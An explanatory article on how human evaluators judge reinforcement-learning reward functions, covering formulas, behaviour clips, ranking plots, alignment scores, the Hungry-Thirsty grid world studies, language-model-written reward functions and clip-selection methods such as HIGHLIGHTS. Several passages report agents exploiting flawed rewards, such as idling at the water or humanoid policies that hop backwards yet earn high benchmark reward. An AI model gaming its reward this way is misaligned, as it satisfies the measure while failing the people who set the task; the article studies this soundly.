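# Showing Reward Functions to Human Evaluators: Behaviour Clips, Plots and Alignment Scores

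## Reward functions and the people who judge them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and receiving a number after each step. The reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. Training pushes the agent towards the behaviour that earns the highest total, so a mistake in the rule leads the agent to behave wrongly. If the rule for a driving agent penalises crashes too lightly, the agent can learn to take risks that passengers would not accept.

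Somebody has to look at a proposed reward function and decide whether it captures what people want. That evaluator might see the function itself, a video of an agent's behaviour, a chart, or a single score for how well the function agrees with a person's preferences. Researchers have only begun to test which of these helps. The two most direct experiments had 11 participants each and came from overlapping teams, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on related questions.

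### From single rewards to a ranking

A car that has to reach a destination might have a reward function that gives 10 on the step when it arrives, −50 on the step when it crashes, and 0 on every other step. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states (the car's position and speed) and actions (steering, braking), such as a single trip. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. A safe trip to the destination has a return of 10, a trip that ends in a crash has −50, and a trajectory in which the car stays parked has 0.

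Those three returns rank the safe trip first, the parked car second and the crash last. The ranking follows from the arithmetic, so nobody has to write it down. The same arithmetic ranks any other trajectories that start from the same point.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Because traffic is unpredictable, one policy can produce many different trajectories. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), the source of the three returns above, also describes a policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is higher than the parked car's return, although the paper notes that a human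 would probably rather stay parked.

| Behaviour | Expected return | Place under the reward function | Place a person would probably give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe nine times in ten, otherwise a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked car | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

This reward function gets one comparison wrong, the one that matters most for safety, although it rewards arrival, punishes crashes, and contains no numbers that look absurd.

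Designers usually also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The discount factor alone can change how trajectories rank. Suppose the safe trip takes 20 steps and the car receives a penalty of 0.1 for each step in motion. With γ = 0.99, the trip's return is about 6.4, compared with 0 for the parked car. With γ = 0.8, the reward for arriving shrinks to about 0.14 while the early penalties hardly shrink, so the trip's return is about −0.35 and parking ranks higher. An evaluator who sees the formula without the discount factor is missing part of the rule. Knox gives discounting its own heading among the causes of misalignment in his lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*.

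Many reward functions are weighted sums of reward features, such as arrivals, crashes or fuel. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, call a reward function human-aligned if it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. For weighted sums, they turn each preference into an inequality on the weights. In the car example, a person who prefers parking to the one-in-ten crash requires that 0.9 × (arrival weight) + 0.1 × (crash weight) be below zero. If the arrival weight is 10, the crash weight must be lower than −90. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so doubling every weight does not make the reward function stricter.

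### The expert, the practitioner and their three jobs

The person who knows what an agent should do often can't write a reward function for it. Muslimani and colleagues distinguish the domain expert, who understands the task but usually lacks training in reinforcement learning, from the practitioner, who designs or selects the reward function and trains agents on it. The expert might state preferences, constraints or desired outcomes, which the practitioner has to encode. The practitioner can fail by misunderstanding the expert, or by understanding the expert but choosing weights that don't reflect what the expert wants.

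The experiments simplify this arrangement. In their 2025 study, the expert's ranking came from the task's own success measure. In the follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the paper's authors played the expert and chose the better of two clips 148 times. The participants were practitioners working from preferences already collected, so neither study shows how well an outside expert can state preferences.

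Practitioners judge reward functions for at least three purposes. First, they may need to choose between finished ones, such as versions with crash weights of −50 and −100. The 2025 study tested this, always with two candidates at a time. Second, they may need to tune the weights, trying −60, then −80, and so on until the ranking is correct. The 2026 study tested tuning in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Its reward function has eight features on very different scales. Third, they may need to find the fault in a reward function that is already causing problems. The fault could be a weight, a missing feature or the discount factor. Knox's slides list finding misalignment and designing an aligned reward function as separate topics.

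The information an evaluator needs depends on the task. An evaluator can choose between two candidate reward functions by comparing their alignment scores. Finding a faulty weight takes more information, because a low score indicates a problem but doesn't identify the weight responsible.

### What an evaluator can look at

The most basic display is the formula, written as a list of weights or as code. Participants in the Lunar Lander study got descriptions and pseudocode for the eight features. The formula is complete if the discount factor comes with it, but the evaluator has to imagine what behaviour would earn a high total.

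Behaviour clips are videos or animations of trajectories, and what they show about a reward function depends on where the trajectories come from. Some clips show rollouts, which are trajectories from a policy trained on the reward function being judged. These show what that reward function led to, at least with that training method. Other clips show trajectories from elsewhere that the domain expert has ranked or compared. The practitioner can learn from these what the expert wants, but nothing about the reward function being judged without further calculation. Both of the small experiments used this second kind.

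An alignment score summarises the comparison in one number. The experiments used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which ranges from −1 for complete disagreement with the expert to 1 for complete agreement.

A ranking plot shows the comparisons separately. One vertical axis lists the trajectories in the expert's order, another lists them in the order that the reward function implies, and a line joins each trajectory's two positions. In the car example, the lines for the parked car and the risky driving style would cross, and the other two would run straight across. The evaluator can see which trajectories changed places but can't tell from the plot why they did.

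To see why, it helps to split a return into its reward features. The risky style's expected return of 4 consists of 9 from arrivals and −5 from crashes, which makes it easy to see how weak the crash penalty is. A plain return explains less than this breakdown but more than a score. Participants in the Lunar Lander study saw this kind of return for every trajectory in every pair, whether or not they also saw TAC.

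"Visualisation" can mean footage of behaviour or a chart of how a reward function ranks behaviour. The 2025 study compared choices made from the reward functions alone, with a TAC score added, and with both the score and a ranking plot. Participants could replay the clips in every condition, including the one that otherwise gave them only the reward functions, so the comparison does not test the effect of video. The plot always appeared with a TAC score, so the study does not show what effect the plot has on its own.

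### The Hungry-Thirsty grid world

Much of the evidence comes from one small simulated task. Booth, Knox and colleagues adapted it from a 2009 design by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and the 2025 study reused it.

The agent lives on a grid of 4 by 4 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it can move one cell, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty. The agent becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the step before. An episode lasts 200 steps, and success is the number of steps without hunger.

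A good agent therefore stands at the food and eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks, and walks back. The walking uses up time. In Booth and colleagues' version, walls block some moves, and food and water are 3 steps apart in the easiest layouts and 9 in the hardest. Even an agent following the best possible policy is hungry much of the time. Muslimani and colleagues calculated that it would average about 96 hunger-free steps out of 200 in a layout with food and water in neighbouring corners.

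The reward function for this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues write them in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, neither. The function [0, 0, 1, 1] counts the steps without hunger, so its total without discounting equals the success measure. Designers may prefer to add a small reward for not being thirsty, for instance, because the agent often learns faster with it. The risk is that the agent accumulates this reward at every step it spends by the water. An evaluator therefore has to consider how long the agent will stay in each condition as well as how good each condition sounds.

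This makes the task convenient for research. The formula fits on one line, researchers agree on how to measure success, and computers can train agents on it quickly. But the task is very different from driving a car, where no known measure, such as a step count, captures everything the passengers care about.

### How studies measure good judgement

The most direct way to test a choice is to train agents on the chosen reward function and measure their performance. In the 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on each candidate using three standard learning algorithms, with 18 combinations of settings for each algorithm and ten random seeds. They checked whether the participant had picked the candidate whose agents spent more steps without hunger, both at the end of training and over the whole of training. Guessing between the two candidates would succeed half the time. In the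 Lunar Lander study, they ran 125 test landings for each participant's final reward function and counted those with at least one leg on the target pad.

An agent's performance depends both on whether the reward function describes the right task and on whether a particular algorithm can learn from it. Booth and colleagues test the first separately. They say that a reward function encodes the task when the best policy under it is also the best policy under the plain success measure. They check this with value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy from the known rules of the environment. A reward function that passes this check can still be hard to learn from.

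Evaluators can also pick the better function by following a score, so their performance is little evidence of what they understood. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested understanding separately. Participants without AI expertise saw a table of rewards and three videos of a robot or self-driving car, and were asked which video matched the table. For comparison, they did the same with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true when the task ends.

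The time evaluators take can be recorded easily, but it is hard to interpret because a slow evaluator may be confused or may be studying the clips carefully. The times recorded in the 2025 study also excluded the work of producing the expert's ranking, which was needed to calculate the TAC score.

Most of these studies also measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA dates to Sandra Hart's work at its Ames Research Center in the 1980s. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) describes the full procedure. Respondents first see all 15 pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. They then rate each scale from 0 to 100. The final score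 is the average of these ratings, weighted by the earlier choices.

Researchers often skip the weighting and average the six ratings directly, which can change the score considerably. Among the seven people who completed the full version in Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's small survey, the same ratings averaged about 65 with weights and 52 without. The reward-function studies also differ in method. The 2025 study used a modified questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7 and three extra questions, on confidence, the helpfulness of the feedback and how easily participants could use it. The Lunar Lander study took the unweighted average, and Rani and colleagues used ratings from 0 to 20. It is reasonable to compare workload scores between conditions within one of these studies, but not between studies.

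The measures can also give conflicting results within a single study. Rani and colleagues' participants matched videos to rewards about as accurately as to goals, yet most said goals were easier to predict from. If the researchers had asked only for opinions, goals would have looked like the clearer format, which the video test doesn't support.

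## Judging a reward function from its formula and from agents trained on it

An evaluator can read the four weights of a Hungry-Thirsty reward function in a few seconds, but working out what they reward over 200 steps takes longer. Consider the weights (−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 10, 10), in the order hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither. Both functions give the highest reward for steps on which the agent is not hungry. Apart from a factor of ten, which doesn't affect how trajectories rank, they seem to differ only in the first function's small penalty and small bonus.

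In trajectory A the agent never eats, and in trajectory B it eats a little. B is better because the agent is hunger-free for 30 steps, compared with 0 in A. The undiscounted returns are as follows.

| Trajectory | Steps | Return under (−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1) | Return under (0, 0, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 hungry but not thirsty, 20 hungry and thirsty | 180 × 0.2 − 20 × 0.05 = 35 | 0 |
| B | 30 fed, 170 hungry and thirsty | 30 × 1 − 170 × 0.05 = 21.5 | 30 × 10 = 300 |

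The first function ranks A above B. A fed step earns five times as much as a step on which the agent is merely not thirsty, but A has six times as many of those steps as B has fed ones. With the other weights unchanged, B ranks higher only if the bonus is below 0.125. A person reading only the formula could not tell that a bonus of 0.2 is too large but 0.12 is not.

Trajectory B is idealised. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty, so it would have to eat about 30 times in a row before it first gets thirsty, and the chance of that is less than 5%. Trajectory A is realistic, since it is roughly what happens when an agent stands at the water for the whole episode and drinks whenever it gets thirsty.

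The first function can still be useful. The best possible agent in an easy layout is fed on about 96 steps. Even if it were hungry and thirsty on all the others, its return would be 96 − 104 × 0.05 = 90.8, far above the 35 for standing at the water. The mistake affects the ranking of mediocre trajectories, which are most of what an agent produces while it is still learning.

### How experts chose their weights

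Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design reward functions for this world. The participants came from four US research universities and had either used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Seventeen were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were research master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and thought aloud while training at least three agents. Each earned $40, plus $10 if their final agent ranked in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a 6 by 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 by 4 grid.

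The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and the reward function was supposed to work for every layout. Of the 30 final functions, 25 encoded the task when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts failed to write a function that worked for every layout.

Distance matters because thirst can return on the way. With a 0.1 chance of thirst at each step, an agent that leaves the water has about a 39% chance of finishing a nine-step walk to the food without needing to drink again. The agent must therefore walk a lot for few fed steps, so a modest bonus for staying near the water can outweigh the benefit of eating.

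The participants' remarks suggest how they chose the weights. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, and judged not being thirsty better than not being hungry. Under the resulting weights, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of the participants reasoned this way, ranking how good each state is at a given moment. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might spend a long time in one state.

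Participants didn't always avoid this problem, even when they noticed it. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The function this participant submitted, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], contains such a reward, and it fails when food and water are in opposite corners.

Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and 28 of the 30 tried more than one. About half pointed to a specific error at least once before making a change. One realised, for example, that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty also applied while the agent walked back to the water. Others picked numbers that felt about right and trained again. All but one added rewards beyond the plain success measure, [0, 0, 1, 1], although every available algorithm could learn from that measure alone.

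These people were writing reward functions, and someone reviewing a colleague's function might be more careful. The 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues is closer to a review. Practitioners in that study chose the better of two reward functions less often when they saw only the functions than when they also saw an alignment score.

### Checks with pencil and paper

An evaluator can find some of these mistakes without training anything. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight sanity checks:

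- Look for rewards that are meant to speed up learning but change which behaviour is best.
- Compare the function's ranking of a few trajectories with a person's ranking.
- Work out how much risk the function tolerates.
- Look for loopholes that an agent could learn to exploit.
- Look for aspects of good behaviour that the function leaves out.
- Look for features that overlap, so that the same thing counts twice.
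- Ask whether the designers arrived at the function by trial and error.
- Ask whether they have specified the whole problem, including the discount factor.

Comparing trajectories A and B is an example of the second check. The third check takes one line of algebra. In the driving example, a car that crashes with probability p has an expected return of 10(1 − p) − 50p, which equals the parked car's 0 when p is one sixth. Under this reward function, a car that crashes on one trip in six is therefore no worse than a parked one. A passenger can reject that crash rate without knowing any reinforcement learning, but would find it harder to judge a weight of −50.

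The last two checks concern how designers work, and Knox and colleagues found problems with both in research on autonomous driving. For eight publications, the designers told them how they had developed the reward function, and in every case they had adjusted weights or features by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Only one of the ten papers they examined closely gave a thorough account of the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors, so an ordinary reader couldn't have calculated the returns.

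Checking a reward function from its formula exposes a flaw only if the evaluator thinks of a trajectory where the function fails. Someone who only imagines food and water close together will approve functions that fail when the two are far apart.

### Train, watch, revise

Most practitioners let an algorithm find the trajectories for them. In a survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The procedure usually goes like this:

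1. The practitioner settles on a reward function, a discount factor, a learning algorithm with its settings, and an amount of training.
2. The algorithm trains an agent.
3. The practitioner runs the trained policy several times and records the rollouts.
4. Somebody watches them and decides whether the agent does what they wanted.
5. If it doesn't, the practitioner changes something, often the weights, and starts again.

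The check is useful because it turns up behaviour that nobody imagined, but at the fifth step the practitioner may change the wrong thing. Suppose two agents both stand at the water for a whole episode, so their clips look the same. One learned from [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], under which this is the best policy, so the weights are at fault. The other learned from (−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1) in an easy layout, where standing at the water earns about 35 but a return of more than 90 was possible, so its training fell short.

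An evaluator who dislikes an agent's behaviour can compare returns to determine whether the reward function or the training is at fault, which clips alone don't show. This requires finding or staging a trajectory they prefer to the agent's and calculating both returns with the same discount factor. If the preferred trajectory has the higher return, the agent failed to learn what the function rewards. If it has the lower return, the function ranks the two trajectories wrongly, and longer training won't help.

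Booth and colleagues tested how much results depend on the learning algorithm and its settings. They took 5,196 weightings for the Hungry-Thirsty world, leaving out those that obviously rewarded staying at the water, and trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the weightings again by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training.

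The rankings hardly agreed. Their Kendall's tau-b correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Agents trained on the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 12,600 hunger-free steps over all of training when the discount factor was 0.99, and about 94,300 when it was 0.8.

Another experiment compared Q-learning with three algorithms that train neural networks, using 107 participant-written reward functions that encode the task in the easy layouts. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most striking case, the function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] produced 232,055 hunger-free steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. An evaluator who watched only the A2C agents would have rejected a function that worked well with DDQN.

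Some of this disorder is due to chance, since ten agents per function is a small sample and the researchers picked the extreme cases afterwards. When they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages moved closer together, to about 139,000 and 15,000, but still differed ninefold.

The experts in the hour-long sessions had the same problem. Booth and colleagues took 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that encoded the task at least in the easy layouts, and retrained agents on every function they had tried, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of these participants had discarded a function that produced much better results than their submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. One participant discarded [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. Training with DDQN gave 138,092 hunger-free steps on the discarded function and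 1,031 on the submitted one.

The researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. But participants were asked to produce the best agent with an algorithm they chose themselves, so a reward function that suits only that algorithm can be a reasonable answer. It becomes a problem when someone else reuses the function or treats it as a description of the task.

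An agent may also look bad because training stopped early. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) compared candidate reward functions for a racing game. A full training run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, but they trained the agents for comparison for a fifth of that length and note that these agents had probably not converged. Such long runs encourage people to watch agents that are still learning, which favours reward functions that teach agents quickly over ones that would produce better agents after full training.

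### When the agent looks fine

Good behaviour is weaker evidence than it appears. In the driving example, a policy crashes on one trip in ten, so someone who watches five trips has a 59% chance of seeing no crash.

The test environment may also hide a flaw in the reward function. At least 11 of the 30 experts submitted a function that encodes the task when food and water are close together but fails when they are far apart. An agent trained on such a function with food and water close together could look perfect. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) start from this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*. Designers make sure that the reward function works in the training scenarios they have in mind, but the agent later meets new ones. The researchers propose treating the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the scenarios it was written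 for.

Making the test harder doesn't reliably lead to a better reward function. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, simulated a designer who revises a driving reward function after each new test environment. Environments picked by their method led to better reward functions than those picked at random or for their apparent difficulty. One useful test was a road with only two other cars, on which the autonomous car crashed.

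Clips leave out whatever the camera doesn't record, and an agent that behaves well after short training may find a loophole if trained longer. Muslimani and colleagues add that the check happens only after training. It is therefore of little use when an agent learns during deployment and the mistakes it makes while learning matter.

### People choosing among machine-written reward functions

Language models can now write candidate reward functions. The model receives a description of the task and the environment and writes several functions as code, usually weighted sums of features. An algorithm trains an agent on each function, and the model revises the best one for the next round. Eureka, an early and influential system of this type, uses a benchmark score to select the best function. Where no such score exists, people can watch the agents' rollouts and choose.

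In two studies of this kind, the people choosing had little information. *ICPL* (2024) used seven volunteers, whose preferences steered the search, and 20 more, who judged the results of different methods. None had experience with the tasks. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), seven people aged 19 to 30 did a similar job for simulated robots such as a quadcopter, a humanoid and a robotic hand, and saw only videos of the final policies.

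These volunteers could filter out very poor results. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* describes one of them choosing among six humanoid policies. The volunteer correctly rejected two in which the robot mostly spun around, and recognised that two others were slightly slow. The volunteer then picked the slower of the remaining two, because a small difference in direction made it look faster. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but a speed readout beside the video would have prevented this mistake.

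Ma and colleagues measured how often people agree by asking ten people who knew the racing game to compare pairs of agents trained on machine-written reward functions. The brief was to win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Each person judged 20 to 30 pairs from video, and at least two people judged each pair. They agreed with one another 78.54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, matched the people's judgments in 74.14% of cases when given both video and driving data, and in 62.96% when given video alone.

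Agreement does not establish that the judgements were accurate, and there was no independent measure of sportsmanship to check them against. The agents in these pairs were also only partly trained, so people were comparing early results rather than what each function would eventually produce.

In the racing system, the vision-language model chose the best agent in each round, and one of the researchers then wrote comments on it. With these comments, all ten final agents kept their collisions and time off the track within limits set by an expert-designed agent. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten did. A simpler version with one candidate per round still reached eight of ten with human comments. Ten runs per version is not many, but in these runs a person's description of what was wrong seems to have helped more than having more candidates.

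*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write and revise reward functions using a video model's comments on the rollouts. People judged only the finished policies. For three gaits (a sideways crab-crawl, a spider-like creep and a canter), they preferred ROOT's policy in 51% to 63% of comparisons.

The lower figure shows barely any preference, and the comparison pooled the rival systems. On the crab-crawl, two of the five rivals got less than 2% of their footfalls right, so a win against the group is weak evidence of how ROOT compares with the best of them. The best rival scored about 65% on that measure and ROOT about 48%, yet people favoured ROOT overall. Sadikoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that footfall timing doesn't capture everything people mean by a crab-crawl. That is plausible, since their instructions also asked for a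 low, stable body. It is equally possible that viewers couldn't follow the timing of four legs in a video.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) comes closest to measuring what people can see in a trained agent's behaviour. It compares systems in which the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the reward functions. Two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips of the trained agents on 22 tasks, without knowing which system each clip came from. They scored how fully the agent had completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table shows their completion ratings alongside the benchmark's score for the same episode, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

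| Set of tasks | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm moves objects) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot arm cares for a person) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Anyone can see on video whether a drawer is open. The two low correlations have different causes. On the care tasks, the raters were too generous because the arm reached the person and held a sensible pose, and the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. The raters also couldn't see force on video. In one rollout of a policy for scratching an itch, the arm pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

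Where the raters and the benchmark disagreed on the humanoid tasks, the raters were probably right. Nine of the 67 policies earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that hop backwards or rock on the spot, and these earned about as much reward. Someone watching a clip would have immediately rejected these two policies, which an evaluator with only the score would have accepted.

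The study had only two raters, both authors, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern, and the correlation for the care tasks could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.76. The raters agreed well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83, and less well on naturalness, with 0.54. Their confidence was a poor guide to which ratings needed checking, since their least confident ratings were no further from the benchmark than their medium-confidence ones. Because the raters did not choose between reward functions, the study measures only how well people read a clip.

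The same experiments suggest that an agent's improvement reveals little about the reward function it was trained on. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared the functions with those supplied by the benchmarks, using a distance that is 0 when two functions lead to the same best policies. Over five rounds of revision, most of the systems came no closer to the benchmark's function. On the two sets of tasks where the researchers calculated this distance, it had almost no correlation with performance (−0.08 and 0.08). Agents improved under functions that still differed from the benchmark's, and the humanoid tasks show that the benchmark's function can also be wrong.

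A vision-language model had been scoring some videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome. Nobody noticed until a person watched them, and the researchers had to record those rollouts again from another view.

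## Judging a reward function from selected clips of behaviour

Most rollouts are uneventful, so an evaluator can learn more from a few well-chosen clips than from hours of random footage. The evaluator has to infer from those clips what behaviour the reward function rewards, then predict what an agent trained on it would do in situations the clips don't show.

Suppose two reward functions for driving, A and B, both subtract 1 for each second of delay and a fixed penalty for cutting in front of another car. The penalty is 2 in A and 6 in B. A car that has to change lanes can either cut in or wait for the other car to pass.

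| Situation | Best behaviour under A | Best behaviour under B |
|---|---|---|
| The next lane is empty | Change lanes at once | Change lanes at once |
| Waiting costs 1 second | Wait (−1 against −2) | Wait (−1 against −6) |
| Waiting costs 4 seconds | Cut in (−2 against −4) | Wait (−4 against −6) |

An evaluator who sees only the empty lane and the one-second wait can't tell the two functions apart, and more clips of those situations wouldn't help. The one-second clip shows only that the penalty is greater than 1. If the car cuts in when waiting would take 4 seconds, the penalty must be below 4. The evaluator still can't predict what the car would do when faced with a three-second wait, because a car with a penalty of 2 would cut in and a car with a penalty of 3.5 would wait.

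This reasoning only works if the car has learned the best behaviour under its reward function, which training doesn't guarantee. The evaluator also has to know which reward features matter. Someone who thinks the function penalises steering will explain the same wait differently.

### Clips chosen to teach the objective

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, wrote an algorithm that looks for the most informative clips. They used a simulated motorway with one other car and a reward function with five features: distance to the other car, acceleration, change of speed, turning and progress towards the goal. The algorithm works as follows:

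1. It draws many candidate sets of weights and treats them all as equally likely at first.
2. It calculates the car's best trajectory under the true weights in each of 21,216 traffic situations.
3. It estimates how a viewer's beliefs would change after each possible clip. The probability of a set of weights w after several clips is proportional to P(w) × P(clip 1 | w) × P(clip 2 | w), and so on.
4. It adds the clip that most increases the probability of the true weights, and repeats this until no clip helps or it has chosen ten.

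The difficult part is P(clip | w), which describes how viewers reason. A perfect reasoner would rule out every set of weights for which the trajectory shown is not exactly the best. The algorithm chose only one clip for such a viewer, because every other candidate set of weights led to a slightly different path in the situation shown. Real viewers can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried models in which the viewer keeps a candidate if its best trajectory is close enough to the one in the clip, or loses belief in it only gradually. They measured closeness by reward, by the car's position, or by whether the car made the same manoeuvre.

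The researchers tested the clips on 161 people recruited online, each of whom saw the selection from one model. In six new situations, participants picked which of four trajectories matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong. The best selection came from the model that measured the car's position and used a firm cut-off. It beat the single clip chosen for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but the researchers had first picked that model as the best of five. The number of clips shown had almost no correlation with performance (0.03).

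A comparison with random clips was less encouraging. Another 28 people watched the car in eight randomly drawn situations, and they did not score significantly lower than people who saw the best selection (p = 0.23).

Huang and colleagues found a likely reason in the viewers' errors. Viewers who had seen the car merge behind another car, but never in front of one, tended to assume that it would always merge behind. They did worse than viewers who had seen neither manoeuvre. The one-second wait in the table could similarly mislead people into thinking that the car always waits.

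The researchers then changed the algorithm to also cover the different manoeuvres, and tested it on new participants. People who saw these clips did better than those who saw random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for the study's several comparisons). Randomly chosen clips that covered every manoeuvre did not improve scores significantly (p = 0.159). The evidence for the full algorithm is therefore modest. The simpler lesson of showing a car both giving way and going first, if it does both, has better support, because the number of helpful clips for a type of situation correlated strongly with scores on it (0.83).

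People may not reason about weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that some viewers predict what an agent will do in new situations by copying the behaviour they have seen. There may also be a limit to what examples can teach. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites work by Dragan and Srinivasa in which people learned to anticipate an agent's actions given enough examples, but could never fully anticipate some behaviours.

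These participants only had to recognise a driving style, but an evaluator must also decide whether it is the right one. The method suits evaluators because they have the reward function, and a computer can use it to search for revealing situations. But the method requires the best trajectory in each situation, which is much harder to calculate for a humanoid robot than for a car on a simulated road.

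### Clips of decisions with high stakes

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects clips from a trained agent's behaviour. It measures the importance of a state as the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values among the available actions. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the return from taking a given action now and following its policy afterwards. A driver's choice between two streets matters little if both lead to the same arrival time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay.

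The algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulations and calculates the importance of each state the agent encounters. It keeps the five most important states, replacing the least important whenever a new state scores higher. Each clip shows 40 consecutive states, including ten after the important one, to give the viewer context. A gap between selected states prevents overlapping clips.

Important states can look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already selected and replaces it if the new one is more important. This lets less important but different situations stay in the summary.

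Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose which agent they wanted to play for them. They earned a bonus for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the beginning of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading about the best agent, which took early risks that viewers expected to end badly. HIGHLIGHTS had a clear advantage over random clips only when people compared the agent trained for 400 episodes with the one trained for 2,000.

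In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips more consistently. For the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes, the more diverse summaries raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold over the basic version of HIGHLIGHTS.

Participants weren't always more confident when they were more accurate. In the first experiment, they judged the middle pair more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

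These results show that people can pick the more skilful agent. The three agents differed in how long they had trained, so the experiments don't test whether people can pick the better reward function. The method has a weakness for judging reward functions, because its Q-values come from the reward function under review. If a driving reward function has no penalty for passing too close to cyclists, the agent's actions near a cyclist will often have similar Q-values, and the algorithm will tend to leave out the scenes that would reveal the omission. Amir and Amir raise the related problem that a poor agent's importance estimates may miss states that people consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

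A high-stakes decision also doesn't necessarily reveal much about the weights. Under function B in the table, the two options differ by 5 when waiting takes one second and by 2 when it takes four. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore select the one-second case, where both functions lead to the same behaviour. Under function A it would select the four-second case. A viewer of both summaries would see one car wait and the other cut in, without knowing whether the difference came from the reward functions or the situations.

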